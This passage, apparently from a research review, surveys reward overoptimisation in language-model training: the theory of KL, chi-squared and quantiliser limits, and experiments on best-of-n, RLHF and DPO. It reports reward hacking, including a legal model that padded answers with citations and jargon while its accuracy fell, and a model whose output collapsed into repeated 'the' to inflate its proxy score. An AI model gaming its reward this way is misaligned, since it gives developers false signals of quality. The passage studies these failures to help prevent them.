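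No real language model strictly meets the theorem's condition. A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that occurs.

### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues' second theorem is the converse. If a quantity has a light upper tail, then any limit on the KL divergence also limits how much its average can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. One way to see this is to drop the negative term from the identity for the KL-penalised objective, which leaves

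E[U] ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β · ln Z

for every distribution π and every β. A light upper tail makes Z finite for some β, so the right-hand side is finite. For Gaussian scores with mean zero, the best choice of β gives back σ√(2KL). The theorem applies to any quantity, including the true value V.

Together, the first three theorems give the result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart for KL penalties. If the true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence from the base model close to zero, but their average true value can't be noticeably higher than the base model's. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

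Their fourth theorem does require independence. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the expected true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Since U = V + X, the weight e^(U/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). When V and X are independent in the base distribution, the optimum therefore tilts each of them separately. At a given β, the average true value is the same as if the developer had optimised V itself.

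The error still makes the policy drift further from the base policy than the gain in true value requires. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and both are Gaussian, then β = 0.5 gives an average true value of 2, an average error of 8 and a KL divergence of 10 nats. Optimising V directly would produce the same average true value with a KL divergence of 2 nats. Under a fixed KL budget, most of the divergence would come from increasing the error.

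The fourth theorem is stated too broadly, because it covers every light-tailed error. If X follows a Laplace distribution with scale b, then Z is infinite for β at or below b, so no optimal policy exists there and we can't take the limit as β goes to 0. As β falls towards b, the average score grows without bound. But if V is Gaussian, the average of V approaches Var(V)/b, the same plateau that hard selection reaches under Laplace errors. The limit at β = 0 makes sense only if the tails of V and X fall faster than every exponential.

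### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems for heavy tails show that low-KL policies with high scores exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not find them. Many other families of policies also score highly, and which policy the system learns depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case the true value might rise too.

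Another reason for doubt is that the KL divergence of a finished policy doesn't measure how hard that policy is to find. In the worked example, outcomes above 1,000 have a base probability of one in a billion, and those in the table's last two rows have a base probability of one in 10^18. A training procedure that samples from the model can't reinforce such an outcome until it has sampled one.

On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues describe training setups that would favour such policies:

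- The developer might apply a function with a maximum, such as a sigmoid, to the average score and then subtract the KL penalty. Once the average score is high, raising it further gains almost nothing, so the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence. Every near-optimal policy then has roughly the base model's true value.
- The developer might cap the KL divergence or adjust β to keep it near a target, which is common practice. Suppose that the system can change the quality of its answers, how often it produces a hacked answer and how extreme those answers are. Once hacked answers supply most of the average score, lowering quality frees up KL divergence at little cost in score. Kwa and colleagues therefore consider it likely, though they don't prove it, that the true value would end up near the base level.

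Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards. The penalty can limit the harm if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. But they think real errors are probably not independent, in which case the penalty may not be enough.

### Bounding the score

The most direct way to avoid heavy tails is to cap every outcome's score. In the power-law example, counting every score above 10 as 10 changes only one outcome in a thousand and lowers the average by 0.005, but it reduces the largest gain available for 0.0128 nats from infinity to about 0.14. The cap has to apply to each outcome because bounding only the average score does not help, as the sigmoid example shows.

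Clipping makes the search ignore all differences above the maximum, which is harmful if some of them are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account. Clipping does little harm in other settings, such as Atari games, where researchers training agents routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

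A bounded score also doesn't stop a KL-penalised search from favouring rare bad outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model in which a good output has a true reward of 0 and a judge's score of 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the judge gives them a small positive score γ. If bad outputs together have a base probability of ε, their odds after optimisation are

ε/(1 − ε) · e^(γ/β).

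With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.2, bad outputs make up half of the result at β = 0.029. The judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.0014, so it would look well calibrated.

Expert labels can correct the judge only on outputs that the experts see. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad outputs and each label corrects the score of one output. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that after 1.8 million labels on samples from the base model, there is a 95% probability that at least a dozen bad outputs would still be uncorrected. Hard enough optimisation would concentrate on those outputs.

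They propose drawing the outputs for labelling from a different distribution, the envelope, which weights each output by the highest probability it could reach after optimisation against any plausible reward. Under strong optimisation, about 20,000 labels would then be enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually can't verify.

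### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits the search instead of the score. A q-quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it with the example of a utility maximiser that trades stocks regardless of whether it causes a market crash.

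A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000, whatever the proxy. Likewise, the average of any cost that is never negative rises by a factor of at most 1/q. To guarantee this for every such cost, including one that falls on a single action, no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its base value. Within that limit, the average proxy score is highest when the top-scoring actions get as much probability as allowed, which is how a quantiliser assigns it.

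Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what this guarantees for the true value. Suppose that the proxy never underestimates the true value and overestimates it by k on average across the base distribution. Then

E[V] ≥ E[U] − k/q.

The table assumes standard Gaussian scores and an average overestimate of 0.01.

| Fraction kept, q | Average score | Largest possible average error, k/q | Guaranteed average true value |
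|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is strongest near the top 3%. It requires a base distribution with a small average error and a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate the true value. It holds regardless of how the error's tail falls off or how the error depends on the true value. If the proxy can be too low by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c · (1 − q)/q, which is 0.9 for c = 0.1 and q = 0.1.

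Carey shows that other strategies give better guarantees under other conditions. If the proxy can underestimate without limit but never overestimates by more than c, either full maximisation or pure imitation gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

In Carey's experiments with three simulated tasks, quantilisers had higher true rewards than agents that maximised the proxy, but they did not reliably beat imitation. The strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, clearly outperformed imitation in a task where a one-legged robot hops, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the guarantee, and even there the guarantee didn't strictly apply because the learned policies only approximated a true quantiliser.

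The cap of 1/q also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that chooses from the better half of its options 20 times in a row can make a particular sequence about a million (2^20) times as common as it would otherwise be. Applying the quantiliser once to whole sequences avoids this, but then the agent must compare whole plans.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence also measures how far the optimised distribution P is from the base distribution Q. It is the average of the ratio P/Q under P, minus 1, while KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm under P. For an outcome that has become a million times as common, the ratio is 1,000,000 but its logarithm is 13.8, so the chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to rare outcomes.

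*Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on the true value in terms of this divergence. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value over the base distribution, then

(gain in V)/SD(V) ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in U)/SD(U) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence.

To prove this, we measure U and V in standard deviations from their base averages and write U as ρ · V + √(1 − ρ²) · W, where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no quantity's average can shift by more than its standard deviation times √χ². W therefore contributes at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from V.

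The bound requires a positive correlation, finite variances and an optimised policy that never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy. It does not depend on the shape of the relation between proxy and goal, so it also covers errors that grow in unusual regions.

The guarantee becomes weak under stronger optimisation. If a Gaussian proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, shifting the proxy's distribution up by 1 standard deviation guarantees a gain of at least 0.48 standard deviations in true value. A shift of 1.5 guarantees only 0.26, and at 2 the bound is −1.32, so it no longer rules out harm. If the proxy and true value were jointly Gaussian, the actual gains would be 0.9, 1.35 and 1.8. *Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that the theorem can't ensure an improvement. But everything on the right-hand side of the bound except the correlation can be estimated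 without access to the true value V, and if the right-hand side is positive, V has increased.

For agents that act over many steps, the theorem applies to the occupancy measure, which covers the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. Comparing action probabilities in each state, as RLHF does, isn't enough. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step may choose almost the same actions as the base policy but lead to very different blood sugar levels. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone, no general lower bound of this kind is possible. Penalising divergence between occupancy measures is harder in practice, because developers have no formula for it and have to train a second network to estimate it. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

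### Comparing the limits

In the power-law example, the three measures penalise a rare, extreme outcome very differently. The table's second column gives the penalty for raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 0.001, and the other columns give the smallest penalty that allows a gain of 1.5 by any method.

| Measure | Cost of the rare outcomes above 1,000 | Smallest budget, power law | Smallest budget, standard Gaussian |
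|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.013 | as close to 0 as we like | 1.125 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Largest ratio P/Q | 1,000,000 | 8 | 6.0 |

Under KL divergence, putting more probability on rare outcomes raises a power-law score with the smallest penalty. Under the other two measures, doing so incurs an extremely large penalty, and shifting probability moderately towards a broad range of good scores incurs the smallest. The optimum under a chi-squared penalty increases an outcome's weight in proportion to how far its score is above some cut-off, whereas exponential tilting increases the weight exponentially with the score.

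The Rényi divergences connect these measures. The divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E[(P/Q)^α] ) / (α − 1),

where the average is over the base distribution Q. It tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on a Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit fails. In this class, the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ between 0 and 1. They also prove that the reward of a best-of-n policy grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ).

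Power laws have heavier tails than this class allows, but Hölder's inequality gives a simple condition for them. Limiting the divergence of order α bounds the average score if |U|^(α/(α−1)) has a finite average over the base distribution. At α = 2 the score must have finite variance, so chi-squared penalties work when tail probabilities fall as 1/x³ but not when they fall as 1/x². Capping the largest probability ratio requires only a finite mean. At α = 1.1, the eleventh power of the score must have a finite average, which rules out most power laws seen in practice.

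The measures that restrain heavy tails most strongly also exclude rare successes. *Mild optimization*, a wiki page on AI systems that avoid optimising too hard, raises this as a problem for quantilisers, since a good long-term outcome may be very improbable under the status quo. If the base model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, for example, producing it every time takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, but a chi-squared divergence of almost a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would still find the proof at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if the proxy ranked it first.

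## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward model

The theory shows which kinds of error make hard selection fail, but not which kinds occur in real reward models. To find out, researchers need both the proxy score and the true value of many outputs, at many levels of optimisation pressure. For a chatbot, the true value is usually a human judgement. Tracing the whole curve of true value against optimisation pressure is expensive, because neighbouring points differ so little that each must average over many judgements.

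### The gold-reward method

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true value V. The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as the preferred answer.
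2. Smaller reward models learned from these comparisons and served as proxies.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimised a language model against a proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing. They shifted all scores so the unoptimised model averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

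This design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. The human labels were wrong, so a gold model trained on them would have repeated the mistake. The proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, so they might share errors with it that the experiment can't detect.

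One of their sample questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows both the method and its weakness. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, though few people would rank it above the sponge. The gold score for a single question also fluctuates as the number of answers grows, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

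### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. This is a natural scale because the average of a Gaussian score can rise at most in proportion to d. They found that different formulas fitted the two methods:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d).

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty. The α·d term is the gain, which would continue indefinitely if the proxy stayed equally informative. The β term is the loss, which is small at first but eventually outweighs the gain.

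For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2β·d, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score has slope α − β − β · ln d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β · e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

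The table uses made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | d | Candidates needed | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | | 1.11 (peak) |
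| 100 | 10 | out of reach | | 1.05 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the model. A version with a finite slope there extrapolated substantially worse. The proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula fitted them satisfactorily.

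### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β shrank as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in β can move the peak a long way. With the coefficients in the table, reducing β by a tenth raises the peak gold score from 1.11 to 1.39 and almost doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs, from 55 to 106 nats.

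More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely reduced the prediction error, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons clearly reduced it. The coefficients did not follow a clean trend as the amount of data grew.

Gao and colleagues optimised language models of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was also almost the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

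Adding a KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as expected, because the penalised optimum has the highest possible proxy score for its divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the lack of improvement in gold score may depend heavily on the training settings.

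Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. Suppose that developers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k).

The extra gain is β · d · ln k. With the table's coefficients and d = 7.39, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.11 to 2.65. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail for large k because the curve is wrong near zero.

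### Why Gaussian noise cannot explain the decline

If the gold score and the proxy's error were independent and Gaussian, the average gold score would rise linearly with the proxy score. In the experiments, it rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the error had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law applied.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expects that extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible for the eventual fall in the gold score. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on, and the patterns it learned stop predicting quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. On this reading, the β term measures extremal Goodhart, while regressional Goodhart makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy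 score. The experiment did not separately test this interpretation of the fitted curves.

The result rules out independent Laplace errors as the explanation, as well as Gaussian ones, because under best-of-n no independent error with a log-concave distribution can make the average true value fall. Heavy-tailed independent errors could make it fall, but only back towards the starting level of zero. The fitted best-of-n curve eventually drops below zero, which would require errors that depend on the true value. But a fitted curve is poor evidence beyond the range of the data, and a decline that stays above zero could come from either kind of error.

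### Whether training behaves like selection

Most of the theory concerns selection, which reweights a fixed set of outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps, and each step uses outputs from the latest version of the model. One could therefore object that results about best-of-n are weak evidence about training.

The experiments partly support this objection. Under best-of-n, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion candidates. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to make it fall again. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways that affect neither score, which increases the KL divergence without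 optimising anything. They conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods. A KL limit that is safe for best-of-n could be too strict or too loose for reinforcement learning.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. For both, the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Selection and training therefore show the same overall pattern, but at different numbers of nats.

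Training also differs from best-of-n sampling in which proxies work best. Shang and colleagues showed that a proxy that ranks outputs perfectly can still slow training, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a proxy is always optimal for best-of-n.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning against a proxy reward. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

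Between training steps 15 and 45 of this run, accuracy on a sample of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the reported KL divergence rose from 0.001 to 0.007 nats. A divergence of K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2), so if these figures covered whole answers, accuracy could have moved by at most about 8 percentage points. Unless the small sample exaggerated the fall, the reported figures are probably averages per token, which would not be comparable with the divergences in Gao and colleagues' curves.

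### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model directly on human preferences. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the exponential tilting formula, solved for the reward. With b as the price of the KL penalty, this is

U(y) = b · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant.

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore adjust the language model π until these implied rewards match the human preferences, without training a reward model first.

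Overoptimisation still occurred without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven settings of the penalty. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

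For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, models did best after seeing only about a quarter of the training data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Model size may matter more here than in the 2022 experiment because the language model is also the implicit reward model, so increasing its size improves both.

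The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same general form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't determine the exact curve.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that never appear in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first two answers and with opposite preferences. DPO then only requires those two answers to be equally likely relative to the base model. If they start out equally likely, the model can meet this requirement by giving each a probability of one half, or by making both extremely unlikely and almost always producing the third answer, which is not in the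 data. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

### How much search a given amount of data supports

The 2022 study left open how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the achievable gain in true value grows in proportion to

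√min(log M, K).

Their model assumes that the true values of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain then has two upper bounds. One is the limit of σ√(2K) for Gaussian scores. The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best a search can do is to find the top answer among those in the data that are relevant, which limits the gain to

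σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

This limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is achievable by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers. This reveals the full ranking of the set, or almost all of it if the comparisons are noisy. They recommend a limit of about log(pM) nats, because a tighter limit would waste data and a looser one would risk overoptimisation.

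They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts. They evaluated on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, enough for best-of-n to reach about 8 nats, and also tested exponential tilting on the same answers. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation. They fitted several formulas to these peaks and measured each fit by R², the share of the variation that the formula explains.

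| Proxy | Comparisons | Method | R² for √log M | R² for log M | R² for √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

In the noisy datasets, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones. The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth with √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because the two have almost the same shape over this range. With exact comparisons, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but found no difference for the smallest. The fits held up although the gold scores were not exactly Gaussian. In four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions all had a longer tail towards low scores.

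The law describes the height of the peak, and it would fit equally well whether the gold score fell or levelled off afterwards. In the theory, the achievable gain levels off once K exceeds the limit set by the data. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true value given the comparisons, so more search can't lower the average true value. Real reward models have no such guarantee, so the declining part of the 2022 curves is still needed. The new law adds a prediction of how high the curves rise as data increases, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly.

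The experiments also don't establish where the data limit takes over from the KL limit. If every answer is relevant and K is 8 nats, the upper bound stops depending on M at about 1,500 comparisons, but the guaranteed gain keeps growing until about 4.4 million. Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak grows with M, but left experiments with human preferences and with training the language model itself to future work.

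### Tests against checkable answers

Experiments in mathematics and programming don't need a gold model, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Yu and colleagues' maths experiment, in which accuracy rose and then fell, was one example. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, with up to 8,192 candidates per question and four publicly available reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy at 8,192 candidates, relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

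| Reward model | Parameters | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the weakest reward model made the results worse than no selection, and only the decline on GSM8K was clearly larger than the margin of error. With this reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. The stronger reward models still gave large gains at 8,192 candidates, although accuracy could have been even higher with fewer.

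Huang and colleagues also tested a selection method based on a chi-squared penalty. With the weakest reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a gain of 0.9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With Llama-RM, it did about as well as ordinary best-of-n.

How developers present an answer to the reward model can matter as much as the choice of model. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and scored them with several reward models. They found no statistically supported decline in accuracy when the reward model received both question and answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy for one model, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6 percentage points by 256. The clear decline disappeared when they hid the question but kept the usual format of a user's message followed by a reply, so the missing question does not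 fully explain it. The unfamiliar format itself may have made the scores unreliable.

In a wider test, Gui and colleagues tried 65 combinations of reward model and task. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of them, Eurus-RM-7B on programming problems, where it peaked at 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With InternLM2-7B, Starling-7B and Nemotron-340B, the three that did worse than random choice, accuracy fell from the second candidate onwards. For the six combinations in which the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, the researchers used half of the data to choose a maximum number of candidates. On the other half, this limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32.

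## Measurements of the tails of reward models

For most reward models tested against checkable answers, accuracy did not clearly fall as the number of candidates grew. Light-tailed errors would explain this, as would heavy-tailed errors that only matter with more candidates than were tested. Researchers have therefore looked directly at the top of the score distribution. Some measured how quickly scores become rarer as they increase, which requires no labels. Others checked whether the highest-scoring answers were good.

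### Random and generated text

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the tails of two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. Random tokens are gibberish, so the chatbot's texts are much closer to a base distribution that a developer would optimise.

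The tails were judged from probability plots, which show the sorted scores against the values that a reference distribution would typically produce. The points form a straight line if the scores follow that distribution. When the reference is exponential, the points curve downwards if the tail is lighter than exponential and rise ever more steeply if it is heavy.

The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next score down:

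H = (1/k) · Σ ln( S_i / S_(k+1) ),

where S_1 is the highest score and i runs from 1 to k. Suppose that P(S > x) is proportional to x^(−ν). Of the scores above some level u, a share e^(−νy) then exceeds u by a factor of at least e^y. The logarithm of the ratio therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/ν, which H estimates. If the top four scores are 40, 25, 16 and 12 and the fifth is 10, the logarithms are 1.39, 0.92, 0.47 and 0.18. H is then 0.74, and the estimated exponent ν is about 1.35.

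The formula gives a number for any data, so one value of H can't establish a power law. The evidence for a power law is that H levels off as k shrinks, leaving only the most extreme scores.

| Scores used | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law, P(S > x) = 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The top 0.1% of 30,000 scores is 30 values, which gives H a standard error of about 18% of its value. H also depends on where zero lies, because it uses ratios, and the position of zero is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 10 to every score in the Gaussian column would lower H for the top 1% from 0.13 to about 0.03 without changing the shape of the tail.

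On the chatbot's texts, Starling's scores were roughly Gaussian, H never levelled off, and the exponential plot bent downwards. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens were also roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a Gaussian and included one outlier. For these scores, H stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, which could come from either a power law with exponent 5 or the top 5% of a Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling is probably light-tailed on realistic text.

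They also searched for texts with very high scores. If a model produced the best text they found 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chatbot, its average score would rise by about 0.026 and its KL divergence from the chatbot would be 13 nats. (The subtraction printed in the paper gives 0.019. The stated gain of 0.026 fits a chatbot average of −0.33 instead of the printed +0.33.) Keeping only the top one in 630,000 of the chatbot's own answers would produce the same divergence and, if scores were Gaussian, raise the average by 4.9 standard deviations. The search therefore found no sign of the extreme scores at low divergence that a heavy tail would provide, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

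### Why light-tailed scores do not prove harmless errors

The score is the sum of the true value V and the error X, so heavy tails in V and X can cancel out. Suppose an answer contains dangerous advice and has a true value of −1,000, but the reward model fails to detect the advice and gives the answer an ordinary score of 1. The error is then 1,001. If such losses follow a power law, V and X are both heavy-tailed, but the scores can still look Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in principle but consider it unusual.

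The tail of the scores also can't determine the result of best-of-n, which uses only their order. What matters is which answers have the high scores. For answers that are either correct or incorrect,

odds of being correct at score s = base odds · p₁(s) / p₀(s),

where p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of correct and incorrect answers. If half of all answers are correct, swapping p₁ and p₀ leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged but turns a good selector into a harmful one.

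Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where fewer candidates would help, using only the spread of the top scores. This prediction scored 0.355, no better than guessing (0.5), while the measures based on correctness labels scored above 0.97.

Kwa and colleagues' main explanation for the decline in the 2022 gold-reward experiments is that the reward models' errors depended on the true value. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they measured.

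### What heavy-tailed errors would look like

Kwa and colleagues deliberately created a heavy-tailed error to test how it would affect training. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and formed the proxy reward by adding an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that adjusted itself to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model's texts were still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. By the end, the texts consisted almost entirely of "the", and the proxy reward had passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

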